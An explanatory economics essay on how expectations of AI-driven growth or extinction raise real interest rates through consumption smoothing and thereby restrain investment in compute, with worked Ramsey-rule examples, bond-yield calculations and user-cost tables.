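# Real interest rates and consumption smoothing as brakes on AI investment

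## Saving, investment and the real interest rate

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. It measures how much purchasing power a lender gains and a borrower pays for the use of other people's savings. Companies and households consider it when deciding whether to build something expensive and long-lived, such as a power station or a house. AI data centres are now a large category of such investment. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, puts capital spending by the five largest investors in data centres at $200 billion in 2024 and cites projections of nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion.

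Growth theory implies that the more powerful a society expects AI to become, the more AI may cost to build. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or doubt that they will live to use the money. When they save less, funds become scarcer and the real interest rate rises, which makes every investment more expensive to finance, including investment in AI.

One question is how much this effect restrains spending on compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems, which economists treat as a form of capital, like factories and machines. Another is whether economists can infer investors' expectations about AI from market rates, if those expectations move real rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, argued in a January 2023 essay that they can. They observed that long-term real rates were low and concluded that investors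 either thought transformative AI was decades away or were badly wrong.

Transformative AI broadly means AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or threatens human survival, but definitions differ on how much acceleration is required. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which the same three economists developed from the essay, requires either growth in world output above 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years, or human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) requires only a large and sustained effect on living standards, through either consumption or existential risk. A few decades of 5% growth would arguably meet the second definition but fall far short of the first, so evidence that investors expect transformative AI under one definition is not evidence that they expect it under the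 other.

### Measuring the real rate

Suppose a bank lends $100 for a year at 5% and prices rise by 3%. The bank gets back $105, which buys about what $102 bought at the start, so its real return is roughly 2%. This is easy to calculate afterwards, but lenders and borrowers have to decide beforehand, based on the inflation they expect, and nobody can observe that expectation directly. Chow and colleagues think most research on real rates has failed because economists subtracted a statistical guess at expected inflation from the ordinary ("nominal") interest rate.

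Inflation-indexed bonds offer a way round the problem. The US Treasury has auctioned these bonds, called TIPS, since January 1997 and now sells them for terms of 5, 10 and 30 years, according to U.S. Treasury's *History of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. The principal, the sum on which the Treasury owes interest, rises and falls with consumer prices, while the interest rate stays fixed, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. If somebody holds $1,000 of TIPS at 2% and prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and the Treasury pays 2% on that. Because the bond compensates its holder for whatever inflation occurs, the yield that buyers accept is a real rate. It can be negative, since buyers sometimes pay more for the bond than they will get back in purchasing power. In March 2015 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve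 (the US central bank, or Fed), put the real return on lending to the US government for five years at about minus 0.1%, in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low?* (2015).

TIPS yields are the usual but flawed market measure of long-term real rates. They usually include a term premium, which is extra yield for tying up money for a long time while rates may move, and a liquidity premium, extra yield for holding a bond that is harder to sell quickly. Barsky and Easton (2021), in *The global saving glut and the fall in U.S. real interest rates*, found that 30-year TIPS had on average yielded 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) more than 10-year TIPS, and they treated that gap as a term premium. Reading it as a forecast of faster growth in the 2040s would be a mistake. Economists can try to remove the premiums with a model of bond prices, but the result then depends on the model. Chow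 and colleagues used the raw yields, aware that they include these premiums.

### Short rates, long rates and the neutral rate

The Fed's interest rate, the one usually in the news, is a poor guide to what investors expect of AI. The Fed sets a very short-term nominal rate, and its range in August 2026 was 3.50% to 3.75%, according to Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026). By changing that rate, the Fed can move short-term real rates for a while. Bernanke argued that its influence on long-term real rates is limited and temporary because those rates depend on the economy's prospects. In 2004 and 2005, for example, the Fed raised its rate repeatedly while long-term rates kept falling.

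A 30-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the next 30 years, plus the premiums. An investor might expect short-term real rates of 1% for fifteen years and then, once AI has sped up growth, 5% for another fifteen. Leaving premiums aside, that investor would want about 3% on a 30-year bond but only 1% on a 10-year bond, which matures before rates rise. Investors who expect transformative AI in the 2040s may therefore still accept a low yield on a 10-year bond, but they are less likely to accept one on a 30-year bond.

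Another reason to look at long rates is that the relationship between real rates and growth depends on the time horizon. Over a year or two, as Chow and colleagues point out, causation tends to run from rates to growth, because real rates that are too high slow the economy. Over decades, high growth causes high real rates. Data that mix the two horizons may therefore show almost no relationship.

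The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* defines the neutral rate, also known as the natural rate or r-star, as the real short-term rate one would expect with the economy at full strength and inflation stable. Policy stimulates the economy when the actual real rate is below the neutral rate and holds it back when the actual rate is above. No market quotes the neutral rate, so economists can only infer it. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) quotes the economist John H. Williams, who in 1931 likened the natural rate to faith because one sees it only "by its works". The six estimates that the paper compares for the last quarter of 2025 range from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. The highest was taken directly from TIPS yields, without removing the premiums they contain.

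### How saving and investment meet

Saving is income that people do not consume. Investment is making or buying new things that will yield income later, such as machines, buildings and chips. Buying existing shares does not count, because it only changes who owns a company. Investment depends on saving physically as well as financially, because it uses labour that could otherwise serve consumption. For example, an electrician who spends the year wiring a data centre is not available to wire kitchens. For the world as a whole, saving equals investment by definition, but a single country can invest more than it saves by borrowing abroad, as the United States did on a large scale in the 2000s.

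The real interest rate brings the amount households plan to save into line with the amount companies plan to invest. A company goes ahead with projects it expects to return more than the cost of funds, so fewer projects qualify at a higher rate. If companies want to invest more than households want to save, they compete for funds and the rate rises. Companies then drop the projects with the lowest expected returns, and some households save a little more, until the two amounts match. Fischer (2017), in *The Low Level of Global Real Interest Rates*, a speech he gave as the Fed's vice chairman, described the natural rate as the price that balances saving and investment in the long run. Governments borrow from the same pool of savings. When government borrowing, other demand for funds, or a fall in saving raises the rate and displaces some investment, economists call this crowding out.

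To explain why rates had been so low, Fischer said that households borrow less and save more when they lower their expectations of future income, and that slower growth leaves companies with fewer profitable projects. Both changes lower the rate. AI would reverse both effects. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes a speech in which Fed Governor Barr said that companies would want more capital in order to use the technology, and that households expecting higher lifetime earnings might save less. *What next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) builds both effects into a model of the advanced economies.

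The real interest rate rises both when companies find better projects and when households save less, but investment rises in the first case and falls in the second. Any brake on AI investment therefore comes from households. A high real rate alone doesn't show that anything is holding AI back, because it might equally mean that AI projects look very good.

### Consumption smoothing

Households that expect to be richer in the future save less now because of consumption smoothing, the preference for spreading consumption evenly over time. An extra dollar is worth more to a person when they are poor than when they are rich, so it makes sense to move money from richer years to poorer ones. Students borrow, and people in mid-career save for retirement, for much the same reason.

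Most models describe the preference with two numbers. Time preference, written ρ (rho), measures impatience as the yearly rate at which a household discounts future well-being merely because it comes later. Chow and colleagues also include the probability of death in this rate, although it is distinct from impatience. Smoothing strength, written θ (theta) here and σ in their essay, is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If θ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar; if θ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Economists often quote the inverse of θ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes.

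In a simple example, everyone has an income of 100 now and expects 200 in thirty years. Nobody is impatient, so ρ is zero. Well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so θ equals 1 and an extra unit of consumption is worth one divided by the amount already consumed. Borrowing one more unit is worthwhile as long as consumption later, divided by consumption now, exceeds one plus the interest rate over the thirty years. Each person's preferred choices at different interest rates are as follows.

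| Interest rate over the 30 years | Wants to consume now | Wants to consume later | Wants to borrow now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 117 | 175 | 17 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 150% | 90 | 225 | −10 (saves 10) |

At a zero rate each person would like to borrow 50 and consume 150 in both periods, but everyone is in the same position, so there is nobody to borrow from. The would-be borrowers bid up the rate until people are content to consume what the economy produces, 100 now and 200 later. This requires a rate of 100% over the period, or about 2.3% a year for thirty years. Nobody ends up borrowing or lending, so the expectation of higher income raises the interest rate without changing how much anyone consumes now.

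The result depends a good deal on the two numbers. If people care more about smoothing, with θ equal to 2, the interest rate must reach 300% over the period, or about 4.7% a year, before they stop trying to borrow. If θ stays at 1 and people discount the future by 1% a year, the rate is about 3.4% a year. The Ramsey rule generalises this arithmetic into a formula that links the real rate to ρ, θ and expected growth.

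So far the people in the example have had nothing to invest in. If they can invest in a project, such as a data centre, that returns 150% over the thirty years, or about 3.1% a year, each person will put in 10, as the last row of the table shows. If everyone expected a later income of 100 instead of 200, each would put 30 into the same project. Expecting income to double therefore cuts investment by two thirds, even though the project's return is unchanged. A project returning 80% over the period would attract 22 from each person who expects no growth and nothing from those who expect their income to double.

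The example assumes that the higher income arrives whether or not anybody builds the data centre. With AI, much of the expected income would come from the investment itself, so if a high rate stopped the building, it would also stop the growth that had made the rate high. Accounting for this requires general equilibrium analysis, which determines saving, investment, output and the interest rate together instead of holding some of them fixed. Such models often rely on a representative household, a single imagined household that stands for all savers and consumers, much as the example gives everyone identical incomes and expectations. This is a large simplification in the case of AI. Andrews and Farboodi mention the possibility that AI enriches the owners of risky assets while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Bond yields could then fall even as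 the economy as a whole is expected to boom.

Ordinary people may also not reason this way. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that he does not think many people conclude from the prospect of a richer economy that they themselves will be richer. But he sees AI raising consumption through share prices, which have soared. Shareholders spend about three cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which he estimates adds consumption worth between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP each year. Shareholders can spend more without having any view about economic growth in the 2040s, as long as other investors have one and have bid up the shares.

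## How expected growth or extinction risk raises the real interest rate

Suppose a household can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. If it lends the dollar, it gets 1 + r dollars next year. Each of those dollars is worth less to the household than a dollar today, partly because it is impatient and partly because it expects to be richer by then. The household will keep moving money between years until lending and spending are equally attractive. Economists call this condition the Euler equation, and in the simplest case it becomes the Ramsey rule.

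Suppose a household has time preference ρ of 1%, smoothing strength θ of 2, and consumption that grows by 2% a year. Because θ is 2, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so an extra dollar next year is worth 1/1.02², or 96.1%, of one today. Impatience takes off another 1%, which leaves 95.2%. The household will therefore lend a dollar only if it gets back at least 1/0.952 dollars, a real rate of about 5.1%.

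The same steps work for any values. If C₀ is consumption this year and C₁ is consumption next year, lending and spending are equally attractive when 1 + r = e^ρ × (C₁/C₀)^θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and all rates are continuously compounded. Compounding makes almost no difference at 2%, but continuous growth of 30% amounts to 35% over a year.

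The rule links the interest rate to growth but doesn't determine which of them adjusts. Chow and colleagues hold the path of consumption fixed for simplicity, so only the rate can adjust in their derivation. If households can invest, as in the earlier data-centre example, the rate still equals ρ + θg, but g depends partly on how much they save.

The link between growth and the interest rate also doesn't depend on assuming a single household that lives forever. Chow and colleagues describe a model in which each generation lives for two periods and θ is 1. The interest rate then equals ρ plus g plus a constant that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. In another model, people cannot borrow and face risks to their own incomes, so they want to save more. This lowers the interest rate at any given growth rate, but in the benchmark case an extra percentage point of growth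 still raises the interest rate by θ percentage points.

### Adding extinction and uncertainty

A dollar next year is worth something only if somebody is alive to spend it. If the yearly chance of extinction is δ, the household discounts next year's dollar by roughly another δ and demands an interest rate that is higher by the same amount. In their January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the extreme example of somebody who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects no change in income. At a zero interest rate, this person could borrow $10 and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

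Uncertainty about consumption works the other way. Suppose θ is 2 and consumption next year will be either 10% higher or 10% lower than today, with equal chances. An extra dollar will be worth 83% of today's in the good case and 123% in the bad case. The average is 103%, so the household values next year's dollar more than it would if it knew that consumption would stay the same, and it accepts a rate about three points lower. This is precautionary saving. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve, the full formula is:

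r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²σ²

In this version, g is expected log consumption growth and σ² is its variance. The last term is small in ordinary times. If θ is 2 and annual growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the term lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point. It matters more for long bonds when people are unsure about the long-run growth rate, because an error in that rate compounds every year. Andrews and Farboodi derive a version in which the term grows in proportion to the horizon. With θ at 2 and a standard deviation of one point in the long-run growth rate, the term would lower a one-year rate by 0.02 points and a 30-year yield by 0.6 points. Its size under transformative AI is disputed.

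Expected growth and extinction risk both raise the real interest rate because they make a future dollar less useful. Andrews and Farboodi consider the extreme case, an unknown date after which asset holdings no longer matter to anyone, either because humans are extinct or because the economy is so productive that everybody can consume without limit. A bond that matures after that date is worthless to its owner in either case, so both possibilities affect its price in the same way.

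The extinction term does not cover catastrophes that some people survive. A war or pandemic that destroyed much of the world's wealth would leave survivors poorer and badly in need of their savings. If bonds still paid out, people who feared such a disaster would want to hold more of them, and the real interest rate would fall.

The following table gives the real rate for different growth rates, with ρ at 1% and no extinction risk or uncertainty.

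| Consumption growth | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

Chow and colleagues use the values in the θ = 1 column for their illustration, and note that real rates in their historical data never exceeded 5%. Raising the rate from 3% to 31% through extinction risk alone would require a δ of 28%, which is about a 24% chance of extinction each year. A δ of 1% would add only one point to the rate, although it compounds to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years. So when people are certain of what is coming, explosive growth raises interest rates far more than most commonly discussed extinction risks do.

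### Estimates of smoothing strength

Economists estimate θ by rearranging the Ramsey rule as g = (r − ρ)/θ. When the real interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household plans consumption growth that is 1/θ points faster. This 1/θ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If households hardly react to the rate, the elasticity is low and θ is high, so only a very large change in the rate would make them accept an uneven path of consumption.

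Havranek (2013) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity from 169 published studies and found that researchers had reported negative and statistically insignificant results too rarely. A negative elasticity makes little sense in theory, so a researcher who found one might suspect a mistake and try another specification. Havranek calculated that this selective reporting had raised the average estimate by about 0.5. After correcting for it, he got an elasticity of zero from data on whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 from data on individual households that own assets. In the journal version, *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015), he added that selective reporting affected the estimates much more than any choice of method except the choice between the two kinds of data.

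More recent estimates use cleaner comparisons or better data on expectations, but they still disagree. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* uses the jumps in British mortgage rates that occur when a loan exceeds certain fractions of the home's value. A borrower just above one of these thresholds can get a lower rate by borrowing a little less, which means consuming less now in return for smaller payments later. Many borrowers end up just below the thresholds, and the size of this bunching implies an elasticity of only about 0.1. Marencak and Nghiem (2024), in *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area*, applied the Euler equation to a survey of consumers' expectations and got 0.7 to 0.8. Their estimates were lower in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands than in France, Spain and Italy.

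The next table converts these estimates into θ and applies the Ramsey rule, again with ρ at 1%. It also includes *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (2014), a Czech National Bank paper that gives 0.5 as a reasonable average for models of the Czech economy, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is wide enough to allow almost any value.

| Source | Elasticity | θ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth |
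|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mortgage Notches* | 0.1 | 10 | 21% | 101% |
| Havranek, asset owners | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 | 6–8% | 26–34% |
| *Cross-Country Heterogeneity* | 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 21% |
| Marencak and Nghiem | 0.7–0.8 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.5–4% | 14–15% |

The estimates disagree partly because they describe different people. Somebody stretching to buy a home may have little room to move consumption between years, while an investor with a large portfolio can do so easily. Real rates depend mostly on people who can lend or borrow freely, so estimates for asset owners are more relevant here than estimates for the whole population. A low estimate may also reflect inattention. People who don't notice that rates have changed won't adjust their spending, but this doesn't mean they would need a very high interest rate to accept uneven consumption.

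Observed real rates are another reason to doubt the lowest elasticities. With θ at 10, the Ramsey rule predicts a real rate of 21% in an economy growing at an ordinary 2%, and no rich country has had long-term real rates close to that. Even with θ at 1, the simple model used by Chow and colleagues gives 2.8% for a world with no prospect of transformative AI, while the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They respond that the model is more informative about changes in the rate than about its level, because forces it omits, such as precautionary saving, could lower the level. This is reasonable for anything that shifts the rate by a constant, but less reassuring about θ, because θ also multiplies any change in growth.

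Chow and colleagues set θ at 1, equivalent to an elasticity of 1, and write in a later paper that economists usually choose elasticities between 0.2 and 2. Havranek considers elasticities above 0.8 inconsistent with the bulk of the evidence, which would put θ at 1.25 or more. If he is right, a θ of 1 understates how much a given acceleration in growth would raise the rate. From the table, I think values between about 1 and 3 are defensible. Across that range, 10% growth implies a real rate of 11% to 31%.

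### How much very fast growth is worth

The same parameter determines how much people gain from very fast growth. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for such growth. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

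Suppose well-being is 6 today and zero for the dead. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to well-being, however rich people already are. If θ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on, so well-being can never exceed 7, and a year of life can never be more than a sixth better than it is now, however much consumption grows. If θ is 3, the limit is 6.5.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a number he says he made up for illustration. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. With θ at 1, it should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With θ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it shouldn't start at all,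 even with θ at 1.

His second model has a single gamble at the start. AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth above its usual 2%. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

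With θ at 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because people soon get close to the ceiling on utility either way. Longer lives justify much more risk, since extra years do not lose their value as consumption rises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which varies risk aversion, time preference and growth in a similar exercise, concludes that society spends far too little on reducing existential risk even when θ is 1.

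A high θ therefore makes fast growth less valuable and raises interest rates more, because an extra dollar is worth little to someone who is already very rich. People who expect to be rich gain little from further growth and would pay little today for a bond that pays out once they are rich. Longer lives would partly offset the rise in rates. If households discount the future for their own risk of dying, halving a 1% mortality rate would lower the real rate by half a percentage point, compared with the eight or more points that 10% growth would add.

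Jones's results concern gambles, while the estimates of θ above mostly concern the timing of consumption. The standard formula uses θ for both, so a household that dislikes uneven consumption over time must dislike risk to the same degree. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023) use recursive preferences, which give each attitude its own parameter. According to Chow and colleagues, the effect of growth on the real rate still depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution under these preferences, and the effect of extinction risk doesn't change. A person could therefore have a θ near 1 when it comes to interest rates and still refuse the gambles that are optimal in Jones's model at that value.

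### A 30-year bond when fast growth is only possible

The rates of 31% and 61% above assume that everyone is certain of explosive growth. If people only think it possible, the rates are much lower. The calculations below apply the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1% and θ at 1, and are not forecasts.

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year now and everyone knows that it will grow by 30% a year from year 15. The real rate is 3% for the first fifteen years and 31% for the next fifteen, so a 30-year bond that pays no interest before maturity yields the average, 17%. If it pays $100 at maturity, it sells for 61 cents today. With no prospect of faster growth, it would yield 3% and sell for $40.66.

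Now suppose the chance of the acceleration is 20%, and otherwise growth stays at 2%. Buyers pay for what the bond is worth to them in each case, so its price is the average of the two prices, weighted by probability. Four fifths of $40.66 is $32.53, and a fifth of 61 cents is 12 cents, so the bond sells for $32.65. That is a yield of about 3.7%, compared with the 5.8% we would get by averaging the two yields. Almost all of the price comes from the case in which growth stays at 2%.

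If the probability of the acceleration is p, the bond must be worth at least 1 − p times its price without AI, because its value cannot fall below zero even if the acceleration happens. The yield on a 30-year bond can therefore rise by at most −ln(1−p)/30, provided the yield without AI stays the same. If p is 20%, the limit is 0.74 percentage points.

| Chance of 30% growth from year 15 | Average of the two yields | Actual 30-year yield | Ceiling |
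|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 15.6% | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The ceiling holds for any growth rate and any θ. The risk of extinction before the bond matures raises the rate exactly to the ceiling, because the bond would then be worth nothing. This explains why the 30-year rate in the essay by Chow and colleagues depends little on how likely AI is to bring extinction rather than growth. In their model, transformative AI has a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year and brings either 30% growth or extinction. When they raised the chance that it brings extinction from 0% to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Their yearly chances compound to about 63% over thirty years, and the ceiling for that probability, with annual compounding as in their model, is also about 6.3%.

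When the acceleration is unlikely, its size and timing have little effect on the yield. A 20% chance of growth rising to 10% would give a yield of 3.5%, compared with 3.7% for a 20% chance of 30% growth. If the 30% growth began in year 5 instead of year 15, the yield would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, whereas under certainty it would rise from 17% to 26%. The strength of consumption smoothing also matters much less than under certainty. With θ at 2, the bond yields 5% without AI and 5.7% with a 20% chance of 30% growth, so the increase is still about 0.7 points. A modest rise in long yields is therefore compatible with investors expecting a substantial chance of a very large acceleration in growth.

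The timing does affect which bonds react. In the original example, a 15-year bond would still yield 3%, so the whole increase comes from the second fifteen years, when the implied rate is about 4.5%. The prospect of AI would therefore be easier to see by comparing 15-year and 30-year yields, because it raises the implied rate for those later years about twice as much as it raises the 30-year yield.

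The formula with σ² is also a poor fit for this kind of gamble. With the mean and variance of the 20% case, it gives a 30-year yield of about 1.1%, lower than if there were no chance of faster growth. The formula assumes a bell curve, and one with that much spread includes economic collapses as well as booms, whereas consumption in this example never grows by less than 2%.

The assumption that the no-AI yield stays the same may well be wrong. Households that think they might become very rich could start spending more straight away. If the prospect of AI raised consumption by 10% today and AI then brought no extra growth, consumption would grow less over the next thirty years, and with θ at 1 the no-AI yield would be about 0.3 points lower. That would cancel almost half of the increase from a 20% chance of explosive growth. Heavy investment in data centres could instead raise the no-AI yield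 by holding consumption down now and leaving it more room to grow later.

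## How a higher real interest rate restrains spending on compute

A saving schedule gives the amount households want to save at each real interest rate, and an investment schedule gives the amount companies want to invest. Suppose households want to save 10% of national income plus another 2% for every percentage point of the rate, while companies want to invest 22% minus 2% for every point. At a rate of 3%, both amounts are 16%, so the market is in balance. The table shows what happens when one or both schedules move, assuming the new AI projects are profitable enough to go ahead at any of the rates shown.

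| Change | Real rate | Total investment | New AI projects | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 16% | 0 | 16% |
| Households save 4% less at every rate | 4% | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| AI companies want to invest an extra 4% | 4% | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Both | 5% | 16% | 4% | 12% |

The second row shows the brake, with total investment down by 2% of income. In the third row the rate rises just as much, but total investment grows. Half of the money for the AI projects comes from extra saving, and the other half is freed up when other companies cancel projects. The higher rate stops the same houses from being built in both cases, so a housebuilder couldn't tell them apart.

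Something like the case in the last row may be happening today. Horwich reports that US private investment has been roughly flat relative to GDP since 2018, despite a surge in spending on data centres, because the share going to housing has fallen. But the Fed's fight against inflation has also held housing back, so the pattern doesn't show what caused the fall.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the competition for savings directly. Investment funds collect all household savings and divide them between AI capital and ordinary capital so that both have the same expected return. If the expected return on AI capital rises, the funds move money into it and cut back on ordinary projects until only those with equally high returns are left.

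People who predict that AI will raise rates are often thinking of companies' demand for funds. Economist Tyler Cowen thinks human-level AI could plausibly raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more fairly quickly, while ageing societies run down their savings. He expects real rates to stay high for several decades, until AI has created enough wealth to replenish saving, though he calls this more a guess than a prediction. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) expects lasting productivity growth to raise rates through its effects on both investment and saving.

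### Foreign saving

A country that can borrow abroad doesn't depend only on its own households' saving. If foreigners would lend any amount at 3%, the rate in the example would stay at 3%. If households cut their saving by 4% of national income, the country would borrow that amount abroad and investment would stay at 16%. If AI companies wanted to invest another 4% of national income, investment would rise to 20% without anyone cancelling other projects.

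The United States is too large to borrow without affecting the rate that everyone else pays. If foreigners lend it an extra 2% of US income for every point by which the rate exceeds 3%, the rate rises by two thirds of a point instead of a full point, whether households save less or AI companies want to invest more. Investment falls by 1.3% of income in the first case, compared with 2% without foreign lending, and rises by 2.7% of income in the second.

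Cheap foreign funds also take time to turn into data centres. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy that borrows abroad and faces a cost of changing its capital stock quickly, so investment responds gradually.

Foreign lending weakens the brake only if the lenders expect less from AI than the borrowers do. If households everywhere expect to become rich, they all want to save less, and the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

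### The yearly cost of using capital

A company that buys a $100 chip with borrowed money at a real rate of 3% pays $3 in interest over the year. If the chip also loses 20% of its value, the company loses another $20, so the chip has to earn $23 to be worth buying. Economists call this $23 the user cost of capital. In its simplest form, it equals r + δ per dollar of the chip's price, where δ now stands for depreciation, the yearly loss of value, rather than extinction risk. Howes and von Ende-Becker use it in *Monetary Policy and Intangible Investment* (2022) to explain why some investment reacts so little to interest rates.

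The next table shows the effect of a rise in the real rate from 3% to 10%. The 13% depreciation rate for equipment is the official US figure that Howes and von Ende-Becker cite. The other two depreciation rates are round numbers.

| Asset | Yearly loss of value | User cost at 3% | User cost at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20% | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| Equipment in general | 13% | 16% | 23% | 44% |
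| Buildings | 2% | 5% | 12% | 140% |

The higher rate adds seven percentage points to the cost in each row, which makes little difference to the owner of a chip, who was already losing 20% a year to depreciation. If spending on the use of each asset stays a fixed share of output, companies will want 23% fewer chips and 58% fewer buildings relative to output. The stock of chips would shrink by 23% in a little over a year if companies stopped buying them, but the stock of buildings would take more than forty years to shrink by 58% even with no construction. A large rise in rates could therefore stop most construction for a long time while companies kept buying chips, though somewhat more slowly.

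If chips make up 60% of a data centre's cost and buildings that lose 2% a year make up the other 40%, its user cost rises by 44%, from 15.8% to 22.8%. The simple formula assumes the price of new equipment stays constant. If chips lose 20% a year through wear and ageing and new chips of the same quality also become 10% cheaper every year, their user cost starts at about 33% and rises by only about a fifth.

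The historical evidence fits this ranking fairly well. The Chicago Fed's *The Rise of Intangible Investment and the Transmission of Monetary Policy* (2023) uses changes in US monetary policy between 1969 and 2007 that were not responses to the Fed's forecasts of growth and inflation. It excludes those responses because the Fed often raises rates during booms, which can make high rates look harmless. Nine quarters after a one-point rise in the real one-year rate, spending was about 3% lower on housing and durable consumer goods and about 2% lower on ordinary equipment. Spending on high-tech equipment and intellectual property had hardly changed.

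The puzzling exception is non-residential buildings, which include data centres. They last a long time, yet spending on them rose by about 2%. The Chicago Fed economists suggest this is because these projects take a long time to plan and because builders switch to offices and factories when housing demand falls. If the second explanation is right, a high rate could make electricians cheaper for data-centre companies by reducing home construction.

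Whether depreciation explains the ranking is less certain. Intellectual property also makes poorer collateral than houses, so companies tend to pay for it with their own cash or by issuing shares. In *Monetary policy and intangible investment*, Döttling and Ratnovski (2023) found that investment in such assets responds less to monetary policy, especially at companies with limited access to finance, but they described the evidence that depreciation is the reason as mixed.

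If finance is the main reason, spending on compute may be less protected from a lasting rise in real rates than the historical estimates suggest. A company with plenty of cash can ignore a brief rise in bank lending rates. But if its shareholders could earn 10% on safe bonds for decades, it would need a good reason to keep their money in a project that earns 5%.

Fed officials have noticed that AI spending depends little on their decisions. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in October 2025 that he did not think data-centre construction was "especially interest-sensitive", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Fed had just cut its rate by a quarter of a point, which lowers the user cost of a chip by about 1%. Fed Governor Cook observed in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* that AI investment was soaring although rates were high by the standards of the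 past twenty years. We can infer little from either observation about the effect of a seven-point rise.

The comparison may also understate how much rates matter for AI developers, because a company that uses a chip to train a model may have to wait years for most of the revenue, even if the chip itself wears out quickly. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today at a rate of 3%, and $39 at 10%. A higher rate would therefore hold back long-term research on new models more than it would hold back the purchase of chips to serve paying customers.

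### When capital is the only scarce input

This section has so far taken the return on AI projects as given. That return could become very high, and stay high, if AI could do all the work that people do now. In today's economy, each additional machine tends to add less output than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If chips can replace the workers, capital can produce everything on its own, including more capital. Output then equals A times capital, where A is a constant, so doubling capital doubles output. Musalem mentions a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI capital also acts like labour, so over some range the return on capital stops falling as companies add more.

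Suppose A is 0.40 and depreciation is 10% a year. Capital worth $100 produces $40 of output a year and loses $10 of its value, so it returns 30%. The real interest rate must also be 30%, because nobody would lend for less when they could build capital instead, and nobody would borrow at more. Putting this return into the Ramsey rule gives:

g = (A − depreciation − ρ)/θ

If ρ is 2%, growth is 28% divided by θ. To grow at this rate, the economy has to replace worn-out capital and add new capital, so it invests a share (g + depreciation)/A of its output.

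| θ | Growth | Share of output invested | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 95% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 14% | 60% | 5 years |
| 4 | 7% | 42.5% | 10 years |

Technology fixes the real rate at 30% in every row, and smoothing strength determines how fast the economy grows. In the earlier example, where everyone's income doubled, income growth was fixed and smoothing strength determined the interest rate instead. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from interest rates alone whether an economy doubles every two and a half years or every ten.

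Households with θ = 1 initially consume 5% of output, while those with θ = 2 consume 40%. If both start with the same capital, the thriftier households take about fifteen years to overtake the others in consumption. Households that strongly prefer smooth consumption don't think the wait is worthwhile, even at a 30% return.

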